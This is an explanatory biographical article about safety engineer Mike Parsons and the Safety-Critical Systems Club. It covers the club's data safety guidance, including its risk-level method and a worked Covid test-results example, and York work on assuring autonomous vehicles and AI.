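# Mike Parsons: safety engineer and director of the Safety-Critical Systems Club

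## Career and posts at the Safety-Critical Systems Club

Dr Mike Parsons is a British safety engineer who has run the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) since 2019. The club is a UK-based professional network for people who work on systems whose failure could kill or injure people or cause other serious harm. Before taking charge of it, Parsons spent about three decades in industry, working on projects that ranged from rocket tracking to healthcare software. He has devoted much of his effort at the club to written guidance for other engineers.

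### Safety engineering and the club

The Safety-Critical Systems Club explains its members' work by contrasting a plane crash, which makes headlines, with the hundreds of thousands of flights that land safely each week without anyone remarking on them. Safety engineers work on air traffic control, railway signalling, car braking, nuclear power stations and medical equipment, and try to make accidents rarer and less harmful.

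A large part of the job is deciding how rare a given failure has to be and then finding evidence that it is that rare. Aviation has unusually clear numbers. In the May 2025 issue of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, *Safety Systems*, Nick Tudor sets out the European rule for large aircraft. No single fault may lead to a failure that could destroy the aircraft or kill people, and the average probability of such a failure must be of the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. McDermid notes in *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable* (2022) that engineers may also argue that they have cut a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may support the claim with a cost-benefit analysis. He thinks the traditional focus on the technology and its users is too narrow for complex systems. In the Uber accident at Tempe, for example, he points to the dull but critical task of supervising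 the car and to a management decision to use untrained gig workers as safety drivers.

The engineer's final product is often an argument. In this field, assurance means justified confidence, supported by argument and evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A case for one use does not automatically hold for another.

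The SCSC held its first meeting in July 1991 and published its first newsletter that September. The UK Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council sponsored the club. The Centre for Software Reliability at Newcastle University ran it for 25 years under Professor Tom Anderson. In 2016 the club moved to the University of York, where Professor Tim Kelly took charge and Parsons coordinated the events programme. Kelly left the university in 2019, having been ordained in the Church of England, and Parsons succeeded him.

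In December 2020 the club became a community interest company, a type of limited company that exists to benefit a community rather than private shareholders. It makes a binding promise, the "asset lock", to use its assets only for that purpose, and it reports each year to a regulator. The SCSC defines its community as safety practitioners in all sectors and organisations. Parsons is one of the company's seven directors, all of whom took office on 16 December 2020, according to the Companies House entry for *SAFETY-CRITICAL SYSTEMS CLUB C.I.C*.

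An individual subscription cost £149 a year in 2025. The club publishes the newsletter three times a year, along with a peer-reviewed online journal. It holds seminars and workshops, and has run an annual Safety-Critical Systems Symposium since 1993. By May 2025 it had thirteen working groups, each made up of volunteers who write and revise guidance on one safety topic.

### From medical imaging to York

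Nearly everything on record about Parsons's career before 2014 comes from Parsons himself. The fullest account is *60 Seconds with … Dr Mike Parsons* (Parsons, 2022), a two-page interview for the club's newsletter. According to its opening profile, he started his career in 1988, working on medical imaging systems. By 1995 he was on his first project at Logica, a British IT company. His work and employers between those dates are not on record, nor is the subject of his doctorate.

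Of his Logica projects, Parsons is proudest of a tracking and monitoring system for Ariane, the European rocket launched from French Guiana. He worked on the system and then went to the launch site to install the equipment. Launch controllers need tracking so they know at once if a rocket strays. Parsons connects this work to a childhood wish to be an astronaut, which he thinks led him into the space sector, then into safety, and eventually to the SCSC. The profile also lists projects in satellite navigation, healthcare applications and civil aviation messaging, without giving their dates or matching them to employers.

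According to the interview, Logica staff reviewing the risks of a new project would ask, "Would it pass the headline test?" The reviewer imagines that the system has failed and caused an accident, then tries to write a snappy tabloid headline blaming the company. The project passes if nobody can write one. If the headline comes easily, Parsons says, the system probably needs more safety engineering.

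The headline test is a crude measure of risk. It reflects blame much more than probability, and it is far less precise than aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour. But calculating a figure like that requires a design and data to analyse it with, and a company reviewing a new project may have neither. Anyone in the room can apply the headline test in a minute. It probably works less well for harm that builds up slowly or faults shared by several suppliers, because these make weaker headlines.

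Parsons pairs the test with the advice to "take a risk!", which he received on that first Logica project in 1995. He calls the advice perverse, coming from his profession, but defends it on the grounds that safety engineering manages risk rather than trying to eliminate it. On that view, the headline test is a way to find the projects that need more work, not a reason to reject them all.

Parsons says that he created both a safety practice and a safety community at Logica. When asked what makes him proud, he puts building communities of engineers ahead of any technical project. According to a biography on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, he led a safety practice of 17 staff, presumably his own team, and a safety community of more than 80 members, presumably a looser network across the company. This was probably at Logica, though the biography does not link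 either figure to an employer. It also credits him with many safety audits, a training course for safety auditors, and work on defining safety management systems and the competence that safety staff need.

His next employer was CGI, the Canadian IT company that bought Logica in 2012, so he may not have changed jobs. The only firm date is July 2014, when he signed *High Integrity Software 2014*, an announcement to a mailing list for safety specialists, as both Safety Team Leader at CGI and programme coordinator of the SCSC (Parsons, 2014). The 2022 profile lists NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, after CGI, but gives no dates or job title. The data safety group's list of meeting places is a poor guide to his employer, because it includes offices of Thales, Rolls-Royce and Highways England as well as those of CGI and NATS.

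By February 2022 Parsons was a research fellow in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) at the University of York, where he worked on the assurance of autonomous systems. He joined the university more than thirty years after his first job in industry.

No employer or post outside the club after 2022 is on record with a date. An undated biography on the data safety page has Parsons "currently working in healthcare projects", including hospital patient records and electronic prescribing. It describes him as the club's director, which he became in 2019, and as chair of the service assurance working group, which Kevin King of BAE Systems was leading by May 2025. The healthcare work therefore belongs somewhere between those years, and could fall before, during or after the York fellowship. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *SSS26 Programme* (2026), for the symposium of February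 2026, lists Parsons under the SCSC alone and speakers from York under the university. That is consistent with the fellowship having ended, but he may have been there on club business.

### Running the club

Parsons had been organising the SCSC's events for five years when he became its head, and he kept the first job when he took the second. The dates of his posts are these:

| Post | Parsons's dates | Other holders |
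|---|---|---|
| Programme and events coordinator | From 2014 | Felix Redmill (1991–2008), Chris Dale (2008–2014) |
| Managing director | From 2019 | Tom Anderson (1991–2016), Tim Kelly (2016–2019) |
| Director of the community interest company | From 16 December 2020 | Six others, from the same day |
| Lead, data safety working group | In post by February 2022 and still in May 2025 | None on record |
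| Lead, service assurance working group | In post in February 2022 | Kevin King, by May 2025 |
| Acting lead, safer complex systems working group | In post in May 2025 | None on record |

The company has seven legal directors, but only Parsons is managing director, the post that Anderson and Kelly held before the company existed. The club's own history also calls him its "leader", and his biography describes the job as leading the club's technical strategy.

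He does this alongside a steering group of about eighteen members, himself included, which has had its own chair since 1991 (Dewi Daniels since 2024). According to the club's *SCSC Steering Group* page, the group has no written constitution, and its decisions count as advice to the club's operations team, which is responsible for carrying them out. On paper, that leaves the people who run the club day to day with a good deal of freedom. The more formal constraints are the company's constitution, the other six directors and the annual report to the regulator.

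The 2026 symposium gives an idea of the size of the events coordinator's job. It ran for three days at a York hotel, with six keynote talks and, on the middle day, parallel streams of papers, workshops and tutorials. It also had an exhibition, a poster session, a banquet and a contest of five-minute talks for people early in their careers. On the evening before it opened, speakers who had never faced a large audience could rehearse in the main hall. Parsons gave the welcome and the closing remarks, spoke with Chris Hobbs on complex systems, and presented the data safety group's poster. Delegates could send questions to his address or one other. He had help from a symposium team of more than a dozen people, whose photographs are in the programme. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2026) reported one of its largest attendances ever but gave no figure. The next symposium is due in Bristol from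 9 to 11 February 2027.

The club also holds seminars between symposia and has started to hold some abroad. For 2025 it scheduled seminars in London in June, in Brussels in October on the European Union's AI Act, and in Munich in December on rail safety. Parsons hosted the Munich seminar with Carmen Carlan, a member of the steering group. Rivett (2026) reported in *Seminar* that many of the talks there were about AI and machine learning, despite the seminar's title.

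In the 2022 interview, Parsons said that running the symposium "gives me a real buzz". He said that what he likes most in his career is being in a community of safety engineers with a common purpose, and he named the SCSC as the best example. The interview appeared in the club's own newsletter, which may have encouraged praise, but his long service is consistent with what he said. He has now organised the club's events for twelve years, longer than anyone except Redmill, who did it for seventeen.

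Parsons has also edited proceedings of the symposium. He has contributed to the club's newsletter, a separate publication, but has not been its editor. The February 2022 issue, for instance, has his report on a seminar about whether engineers can quantify risk, as well as the interview. The club's list of positions names three newsletter editors since 1991: Felix Redmill until 2016, Katrina Attwood from 2016 to 2019, and Paul Hampton from 2019. Hampton still held the post in May 2026, when he reported on that year's symposium in *SSS'26 Event Report* (Hampton, 2026).

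## Guidance on data that can cause harm

A ship can run aground because the chart data in its navigation system is wrong, even if its hardware and software work as intended. Data safety means managing the harm that can arise from data, as distinct from the software and hardware that handle it. Parsons has led work on this kind of failure for longer than any other project at the club. He heads the Data Safety Initiative Working Group, whose *Data Safety Guidance* gives engineers a method for finding and reducing risks from data.

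The group originally complained that safety standards neglected data. When SCSC introduced the initiative, it wrote that hardly anyone in most sectors had considered data as a separate entity, though aviation was a notable exception. Some standards listed types of safety-related data but gave little advice on managing the risks. Many treated data like software, despite its different properties. The police and criminal justice sector produced vast quantities of safety-related data that no safety standard seemed to cover.

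Data had meanwhile contributed to accidents in which aircraft crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway and patients received more radiation than planned. In version 3.7 of the guidance, SCSC (2025) describes 38 cases in which data may have been a cause, from the Battle of Agincourt to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. Most come from aviation, shipping and medicine. The cases show that the problem is real, but not how common it is, because the group picked them for involving data.

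### From a seminar to version 4.0

The work began with a club seminar, "How to stop data causing harm", in December 2012. The working group first met at Logica on 24 January 2013, and then about every six weeks that year. Parsons and Hampton (2014) reported the group's progress to the club's 2014 symposium in *Stopping Data causing Harm: towards Standardisation*. The group's members came from industry, universities and government, and some were independent consultants. They were writing a document that would describe the problem and offer ways to define and reduce the level of risk for the main types of data. Its working title included the word "dataware", to go with hardware and software. The next phase was to be extra material for existing safety standards to incorporate.

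The first draft for outside review came out at the end of January 2014. The group has released a new edition at every symposium since 2015, including version 3.7 in February 2025 and version 4.0 in February 2026. The club held a third seminar on data safety in November 2019 (Hampton, 2020, *Seminar Report*). By 14 May 2026 the group had met 98 times, mostly online since 2020, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

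The guidance and its method are the group's joint work, not Parsons's alone. Every edition credits the group as a whole, and Mark Templeton and Tim Rowe edited version 4.0. Parsons has published much less on data under his own name. Besides the 2014 paper, the SCSC publications list has two pieces from 2023, both written with Hampton: a symposium paper on the risks of "dead data" and a newsletter article called "The Data Risk Zoo".

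### How the method works

Volume 1 of version 4.0, SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), rests on six principles. In brief:

1. Define safety requirements for the data, to address its contribution to hazards.
2. Keep the intent of those requirements as engineers break them down into detail.
3. Satisfy them, with evidence.
4. Find and reduce hazards that come from the way the system uses its data.
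5. Match the confidence in all this to the data's contribution to risk.
6. Keep it all true when the system, the data or the use changes.

Principle 4 covers cases where the data itself is correct. For example, a ship's display may hold an accurate chart, but when the crew zooms out, a small hazard disappears from the screen just when they need to know about it.

The principles set out what an organisation must achieve. The working procedure has four phases, which the group adapted from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. The group says the process "remains substantially the same" in version 4.0, so the tables in version 3.7 are still a good guide to it.

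**Establish the context.** The organisation describes the system, its use, its interfaces and its stakeholders. It then uses a questionnaire to get a rough rating of organisational data risk, from ODR0 to ODR4. The questionnaire covers the severity of possible accidents, the law, the organisation's maturity, and the size and novelty of the system. If the rating is ODR0, the work stops. Otherwise the team lists its "data artefacts", meaning the items or collections of data that matter. A hospital might list "patient data" as one artefact or split it into smaller ones such as blood group. The group advises starting at the highest level that makes sense, to keep the list short.

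To help teams find artefacts, version 3.7 sorts data into 25 categories, plus a further one for data about how far to trust the system. The categories span a system's whole life and include requirements, test data, the settings for a particular site, staff training records, maintenance records and evidence for accident investigations. A team that considers only the data a running system processes will miss most of these.

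To identify the risks, the team works out which properties of each artefact's data matter for safety. Version 4.0 of the guidance lists 24 properties. Integrity means that the data is correct, true and unaltered, completeness means that nothing is missing or lost, and timeliness means that the data is as up to date as required. Others are less obvious, such as "suppression", which applies to data that nobody should ever use again. Whether a property counts as lost depends on the use, because data that is fresh enough for one purpose may be stale for another.

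The pairing of categories with properties goes back to James Inge's work at the University of York in 2008. Inge developed a taxonomy of data but concluded that a rigid taxonomy was unhelpful because the properties of data vary independently of its category.

The team can start from the system's functions and ask what data each one needs, or start from the data and ask what happens if it goes wrong. For the second approach, the group suggests a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which people from several disciplines work through a list of prompts. The prompts about the data's completeness include "loss", "partial loss" and "insufficient". The team should also look at past accidents.

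One property, "Goldilocks", means having neither too much data nor too little. The group illustrates it with a high-speed link between several safety-critical systems. A transceiver failed and filled the link with random noise. The designers had meant the receivers' error checks to catch occasional errors. With so much noise, several messages a second passed the checks by chance, and the resulting behaviour was potentially lethal.

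**Analyse the risks.** Each risk gets a data safety assurance level (DSAL), from 0 to 4. A DSAL is a measure of how rigorous the argument for safety has to be, and not a failure rate. It depends on severity and likelihood, as in this matrix from version 3.7:

| Severity | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: minor injury to one or two people | DSAL1 | DSAL0 | DSAL0 |
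| Moderate: several minor injuries or one serious one | DSAL2 | DSAL1 | DSAL0 |
| Significant: many minor injuries or a few serious ones | DSAL3 | DSAL2 | DSAL1 |
| Major: a number of serious injuries or one death | DSAL4 | DSAL3 | DSAL2 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | DSAL4 | DSAL4 | DSAL3 |

Failure statistics are rarely available for data errors, so the team judges likelihood from five characteristics: how directly an error leads to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect and correct errors. Each is rated high, medium or low, and the lowest rating decides the result. The group admits that this seems the wrong way round, but the reasoning is presumably that one good barrier can be enough to stop an accident. To prevent abuse, the group says a team may count only barriers that are in place, though one generous judgement can still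 lower the whole rating.

The organisation evaluates each risk and can avoid it by changing the design, accept it, transfer it or treat it. Transfer can mean insurance, which moves the cost of an accident but does not help the person it injures. The guidance lists treatment methods in tables that a team can look up by DSAL, property and type of data. Some methods improve the data, while others change the software, for example by making it reject impossible values. The team then reassesses the risk and repeats the process if the risk is still too high.

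### Worked example: lost Covid-19 test results

SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2021) describes how Covid-19 test results went missing because an Excel file cut off after 65,536 records, the row limit of Excel's older file format. Version 3.7 lists the case under the heading "Covid-19 Test Results Silently Deleted by Excel" and also gives it as an example of "dark data", the group's term for missing or hidden data.

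An assessor applying the method to this system beforehand would have identified the context as a chain of organisations that passes results from laboratories to contact tracers, and the artefact as the file of results. The file is "dynamic" data, because the system processes it during operation, and also "interface" data, because it moves between systems.

The most obvious property here is completeness, and the useful prompt is "partial loss". Somebody would notice if every result vanished. If only some vanish, the file looks normal, nobody traces the missing patients' contacts, and some of those contacts infect other people. Timeliness matters too, since a result that arrives a week late may not help break a chain of infection. Using the prompt "too much" under the Goldilocks property, the team would have asked what happens when the file outgrows its format, and so found the fault. But SCSC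 added that property only in version 3.4, in February 2022.

Several deaths are a credible outcome, so the severity is catastrophic. The likelihood takes more judgement:

| Characteristic | Plausible rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Medium or low | Harm comes through missed contacts and further infections |
| Dependency | High | Tracers rely completely on the results |
| Prevention | Does not count | A check on the number of records is easy, but none was working |
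| Detection | High | The deletion was silent |
| Correction | Medium | Staff can restore the results once they notice |

The lowest rating decides the result, which here depends on proximity. A medium proximity rating gives DSAL4. A low rating, which applies if the assessor decides that the route to harm is "lengthy and indirect", gives DSAL3. Two competent people could easily disagree about which rating to give.

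The treatment takes little effort at either level. Staff could use a file format that holds more records, count the records before and after transfer, and raise an alarm if the totals differ. A checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed, would help only if somebody calculated it before the file lost its records. A checksum calculated afterwards would only confirm that the incomplete file had not changed in transit.

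This is a strong case for reviewing data separately from software. Excel had no bug in the ordinary sense, so a software review could well have passed it. Anyone reviewing the data would have had to ask how many records to expect. That would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because somebody would first have had to recognise a spreadsheet of test results as safety-related, and many people who handle such files have probably never met a safety engineer.

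### What version 4.0 changed

The group calls version 4.0 a major rewrite, although the process is much the same. The group split the guidance into three volumes, covering requirements, practical advice, and background such as the accident histories. It also added a sixth principle, on change and reuse, to the five it had adapted from work on software safety by Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, Parsons's predecessor at the club. A new property, "clarity", applies to data that exists but can't be found by the people who need it.

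The biggest practical change is that the number of formal objectives rose from 14 in version 3.7 to 50. In an earlier edition, SCSC had described the objectives as "deliberately small in number and high-level in nature". An organisation claiming conformance must now, for example, plan for missing and obscured data, analyse the effects of malicious data and justify its analysis tools. Some of this was previously optional advice. The new list is more thorough, but it also means more work for the small or lightly regulated organisations that may have no other data safety process.

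The group intends that anyone who conforms to version 4.0 also conforms to earlier versions, though not the reverse. It seems to have made at least one slip. Version 3.7 says that organisations "shall" review past data-related accidents, but version 4.0 says only that they "should", which allows them to skip the review if they document and approve the reason. An organisation that did so could meet version 4.0 and fail version 3.7. Relaxing this rule is odd, given that version 3.7 recommends the review for all systems and calls it simple and cheap.

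### Training data and language models

Machine learning fits the group's approach because a trained system's behaviour comes largely from its data. The group added an appendix on machine learning in SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2020), and version 3.7 has training data as a separate category. Several of the general warnings apply directly to training data. Recorded data may lack the rare cases that matter most, and artificial data for autonomous vehicles may be unrealistic. Nobody can revise a vehicle's safety case each time it learns something in operation, so the group says the safety case has to allow for such change from the start.

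Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, have been harder to fit into the guidance. In version 3.6, in 2024, SCSC judged that most of their known hazards arise at the level of society, the whole system or the algorithm, and so fall outside its scope. But the group reviewed its material on bias and misinterpretation and added a passage on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A year later, version 3.7 added an appendix on AI and autonomy, with sections on job losses, privacy, manipulation and existential risk, topics far removed from data in the original sense. Version 4.0 lists bias, poisoning and omission as problems even for carefully selected training data. It concentrates on physical injury but also allows for wider harms, such as those from misinformation.

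The method probably works best for training sets that a team has chosen and can inspect, such as medical images for a system that detects tumours. The team can ask whether those images are complete for their intended use. That is much harder to ask about a large part of the internet, especially for a hospital or railway that buys a finished model and never sees the training data. The group plans further work on language models and generative AI. Other groups at the club work on the wider question of how to assure AI systems.

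### The case for separate guidance, and who uses it

A sceptic could object that none of this needs its own guidance, because a proper system safety analysis already covers whatever goes into the system, and software standards cover the code that handles it. The guidance partly supports this objection. The group took most of its principles from software safety, and its 25 categories of data include software. The group also acknowledges in version 3.7 that, for system safety, there is "nothing intrinsically special about data-related risks".

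The group replies that existing standards leave gaps and that, in practice, data behaves differently from hardware and software. Engineers can test and approve hardware or software and then leave it alone for long periods, but data changes constantly, goes out of date and moves into systems for which nobody checked it. Data merged from several sources may also have no clear owner. The group presents its guidance as a supplement to existing standards, which normally take precedence where they already set objectives for data. It says that most of its techniques are well established and that the "relentless focus on data" is new.

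That reply is persuasive about practice, though less so about principle. A good enough systems engineer would ask about row limits without the guidance. But many accidents happen because nobody asked such questions, and a list of prompts is a simple remedy.

The full method takes more work, which a software tool called RADISH (Risk Assessor for Data Integrity and Safety Hazards) is meant to reduce. *Data Safety Analysis using RADISH* (Atkins and Atkins, 2023) introduced it to the club's members. The tool records a team's decisions, automates parts of the assessment and helps the team choose among the recommended treatments. Mission Critical Applications Limited develops it with the working group. In February 2026 a working version existed, but the group still called it a prototype and was inviting organisations to try it.

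There is little evidence that people use the guidance. The group mentions a HAZOP in 2020 that used its prompts. The facilitator realised that the team had missed some failures, including the case where a system correctly rejects bad data but keeps doing so for a long time. The group now cites this experience to explain the Goldilocks property, so practical use seems to have influenced the text. Version 3.4 also included clarifications that users had asked for. Neither account names an organisation. Companies such as MBDA, Raytheon and PA Consulting have hosted meetings, which shows interest in the subject but does not show that they apply the method to their own products.

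Evidence that standards bodies have adopted the guidance is also weak. The 2023 article on RADISH only mentions the next version of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Parsons and Hampton were writing about standardisation in 2014, and in 2026 SCSC still describes the uptake of its methods by standards as a hope for "the longer term".

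## Assuring autonomous systems and AI

Parsons edited books about autonomy before he did any recorded research on it. In February 2019, he and Tim Kelly edited that year's symposium proceedings, *Engineering Safe Autonomy*, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Citation index*. The first record of his fellowship at York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) dates from three years later. It is not known how he got the post, but the club was already based at the university and several York researchers wrote for its symposia.

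Autonomous systems, such as self-driving shuttles and some drones, make decisions without direct human control. They are hard to assure partly because they can do harm even when nothing has broken. A shuttle with perfect brakes and sensors may still make the wrong decision for its surroundings, even if the same decision would have been right somewhere else.

### The York programme

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) began in January 2018 on a five-year contract. It had £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and about £2 million from the university for management and leadership, according to its *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018). The programme planned for other organisations to do a significant part of the work. Its founders thought a separate solution for each country would be of little use, most clearly in shipping. In 2024 the foundation and the university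 launched a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

Parsons's co-authored work from this period includes a paper on past accidents, a long guidance document, and a paper on bringing autonomous systems into existing workplaces. There is no way to tell which parts he wrote.

### Would autonomy have prevented the accident?

People who favour autonomy often argue that a machine that never gets tired should prevent some of the accidents caused by tired or distracted people. *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (2022), by Twomey, Hobbs, Dewi Daniels, John McDermid and Parsons, examines accident reports to see where this might be true. Parsons and Mark Nicholson edited the volume in which it appeared.

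The reports came from air traffic control, aviation, roads and shipping. For each accident, the authors looked at the human operator's place in the chain of causes and suggested how the outcome would have changed if an autonomous function had replaced or helped the operator. They also considered what the function would have to do, how engineers would assure it, and how it would interact with the people around it. According to the abstract, autonomy could have made a material difference in some areas. The abstract does not break this finding down by accident.

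The Clayton Tunnel crash of 1861 is a good test case for the method. As a railway accident, it falls outside the paper's four sectors, but Parsons returned to it a year later in work on self-driving vehicles. Three trains left Brighton within a few minutes of each other. A signal at the tunnel mouth should have returned to danger automatically after each train, but it failed to after the first. A bell warned the signalman, who waved a red flag at the second train as it went in, but he could not tell whether the driver had seen it. He telegraphed his colleague at the far end to ask if the tunnel was clear. The colleague had just seen the first train come out and replied that it was, so the signalman waved the third train in. The second driver had seen the flag, stopped, and started to reverse. The third train hit his, killing 23 people.

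The operators in the causal chain are the two signalmen, who lost track of how many trains were in the tunnel. Suppose a machine had counted the trains in and out and decided by itself whether to admit another. With two trains in and one out, it would have held the third, and the passengers would have survived, though they would have arrived late.

The machine's apparent advantage in this counterfactual depends heavily on the new function being "assured", as the paper's title puts it. The function has to work, it has to stop trains when it doesn't, and staff have to know what to do next. The accident began when an automatic device failed, which left the signalmen improvising. A counter that failed in the same way would have put them back to waving flags, probably with less practice.

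A bigger problem is that accident reports are a biased sample. They describe the occasions when people failed and leave out nearly all of those when somebody noticed something odd and prevented an accident. To use invented figures, suppose that human operators have 100 accidents a year, 60 of which autonomy would have prevented, and that they prevent 1,000 others. If the autonomous system fails to prevent 6% of those 1,000, the 60 new accidents cancel out the benefit. Any real estimate would need the number of accidents that operators prevent, which can't be found in accident reports.

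Autonomy can also produce accidents of a kind that people rarely have. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, which is normally the cautious thing to do, and dragged her underneath it. Someone reading reports of human accidents in 2022 would probably not have predicted this. Philip Koopman analysed the crash in a paper for the club's 2024 symposium.

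McDermid pointed out in 2022 that self-driving vehicles might reduce total road deaths without reducing deaths among cyclists, which would be an unfair distribution of risk.

Twomey and colleagues framed their conclusions around the potential benefits of autonomy. That is a reasonable focus, and their attention to assurance and operators addresses part of the objection. But their method can only identify candidates for automation, not show that automating them would make anyone safer on balance. Parsons's other work at York deals more directly with the risks that autonomy adds.

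### Risks that autonomy adds

In July 2022, Parsons and five co-authors published *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne et al., 2022). It sets out how to build a safety case for an autonomous system during its development. The University of York called it the first methodology to define a detailed process for doing this (*New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, 2022).

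SACE splits the claim that a system is safe into two parts. The system must be safe inside the conditions its designers planned for, and it must remain safe when it ends up outside them. The process has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context, including what the system may decide for itself.
2. Find the hazardous scenarios by analysing the system's decisions and its interactions with its surroundings.
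3. Define a "safe operating concept", a specification of how the system must behave to deal with those scenarios.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them at each level of detail.
6. Find and manage failures that the design could introduce.
7. Deal with operation outside the planned context.
8. Verify the result.

For a campus shuttle designed for clear weather, the second stage would include asking what happens if the shuttle wrongly classifies a junction as empty. The seventh would cover fog, when the shuttle has to detect that it has left its planned conditions and then keep the risk as low as possible. The Cruise crash showed that pulling over, the obvious response, can itself be dangerous.

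The guidance stops at deployment. It also leaves out the law, ethics, groups of collaborating machines and the inner workings of machine learning components, for which York has separate guidance. The most important omission is a definition of "sufficiently safe", which the authors assume somebody else has supplied. They give good reasons why defining it is difficult. People may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, there are ethical questions, and autonomy "will introduce new risks" that someone must weigh against its benefits. Neither SACE nor the accident paper resolves this last problem.

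Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised the guidance in July, mainly the stage on verification. Parsons is still listed as an author, but this doesn't show that he was still at York, because he helped to write the original. There is some evidence that the guidance is used. The 2024 symposium included a review of applying SACE to nuclear robots, although two of the review's six authors, Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins, had written SACE. According to the University of York's *Safety of Autonomy in Complex Environments*, the club also held a seminar on the work, with Hawkins and Roger Rivett among the speakers.

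*Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) covers what happens after deployment. The paper gives both men's affiliation as AAIP, so Parsons was probably still a fellow in the winter of 2022–23. They imagine a university that buys a self-driving shuttle, or a factory that buys an automated pallet system. The product comes with a general safety case and some manuals, written by people who have never seen the site. The site already has a safety management system, meaning the procedures, training and habits that keep people safe. McDermid and Parsons ask what the site has to add. Their framework, SODA (Safety of Deployed Autonomous Systems), was then still in development.

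McDermid and Parsons think it could be very hard to say who is in control of an autonomous vehicle and who is responsible after an accident. A remote operator might mistakenly drive the vehicle at an obstacle, and the vehicle might override the command to avoid a collision. There may also be a second operator on site with a hand-held controller. McDermid and Parsons want written rules for these conflicts, including checks that a remote operator understands the vehicle's situation before sending it commands.

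A related danger arises during maintenance and rescue. Anyone about to clean, repair or tow the machine needs to know that its autonomy is off and that nobody can turn it back on remotely by mistake. McDermid and Parsons suggest that fire and ambulance crews may need independent confirmation of this.

Software updates can change how a machine behaves overnight, so staff may need regular briefings. Some staff will skip the safety steps, or "play chicken" with a vehicle to see if it stops. Other risks build up without a fault. A farm vehicle that always takes the same route over rough ground may gradually turn that route into impassable mud. Removing a machine can also be dangerous, for example if it was the one detecting fires.

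All this is sensible, and much of it would be easy to overlook. But McDermid and Parsons report no trial of SODA at a real site, so in 2023 it was more a well-informed checklist than a proven method. They recommend that a site review its whole safety management system after making the additions, because new procedures may conflict with old ones.

### What Parsons has said about autonomy and AI

In his 2022 newsletter interview, Parsons said his greatest worry about the future of system safety was that existing techniques for analysing complex systems were inadequate, because systems were becoming more dynamic and distributed, with hidden complexity and autonomous functions. He wanted "a whole new suite of powerful tools" and better integration of security with safety. Safety engineering has historically learned from accidents, but he feared terrible accidents, for example with self-driving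 vehicles, that nobody would be able to explain.

His own work at York was less radical than that. SACE adds to an ordinary safety process and SODA adds to an ordinary safety management system, but neither is a new tool for analysing complexity. This may just reflect what a company can use now rather than what Parsons thinks it will eventually need.

The 2023 paper with McDermid responds to the fear of unexplained accidents. It recommends that after an accident a site should preserve the software, settings and data of both the machine and the surrounding infrastructure. The site should also agree in advance how it will work with investigators and the manufacturer, and the machine may need the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. These measures would help, but recording what a machine learning system decided does not explain why it made that decision.

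In *The Future of Safe Systems*, Parsons (2023) argued that most people can no longer understand the complexity inside the systems that keep them safe, and "cannot sensibly be relied upon to take over" if those systems suddenly fail. He concluded that systems must be fail-safe, have several levels of resilience, and be able to explain their decisions.

This raises a difficulty for the accident paper, which considered both adding autonomy to help an operator and replacing the operator. If the operator can't take over in an emergency, keeping one in the loop provides much less protection than it seems to. The safety driver in the Uber car at Tempe was there to take over in an emergency.

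At the same symposium, *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* (Parsons, Rivett and Anderson, 2023) compared self-driving vehicles with steam trains. Early railways had some dreadful accidents, starting with the death of William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. Engineers and lawmakers learned from them, and better trains, working methods and regulations followed. Parsons and his co-authors expect major benefits from self-driving vehicles, including fewer deaths. But they think some accidents are inevitable, because machine learning could interact unpredictably with unforeseen situations and human drivers.

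The comparison is encouraging only if investigators can find out what went wrong. At Clayton Tunnel they could examine the signal and question the signalmen. In 2022 Parsons feared accidents that could not be investigated this way, and a railway history can't be used to predict how common those will be.

By February 2024 his attention had widened from vehicles to AI in general. In *Safe AI Systems*, Parsons (2024) wrote that AI's rapid evolution had "shocked the world" and that he expected further step changes. He repeated his complaint that the old techniques no longer work on systems with so many parts and interactions. He also raised the newer possibility that AI might design safety-critical systems and even write their safety cases. He wanted AI assurance to be "meaningful, understandable and trustworthy", and announced that the club had set up working groups on safe AI and on safer complex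 systems.

Parsons did not lead the club's technical work on autonomy. Philippa Ryan led the working group on autonomous systems in 2022, and Alan Simpson later led in this area. The group's guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, reached its fourth version in February 2024. SACE recommends that its readers know the third version.

### AI as the engineer's tool

The proceedings Parsons edited show how the club's interest changed. *Assuring Safe Autonomy* (Nicholson and Parsons, 2020) covers a wide range of safety topics, despite its title. The club's index lists 21 papers from that symposium, three of which have AI, machine learning or neural networks in their titles. All three are about the safety of AI used by others, such as hospitals.

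The record for *AI and Safety Critical Systems*, which Parsons edited alone, is dated 9 December 2025. The book is evidently the volume for the February 2026 symposium. The index again lists 21 papers with it, and this time nine have AI or language models in the title. Five of the nine concern the use of AI in engineering and safety work. One is about whether careful prompting can produce a credible HAZOP. Others cover language models that help develop safety concepts and AI that searches for ways to prevent accidents.

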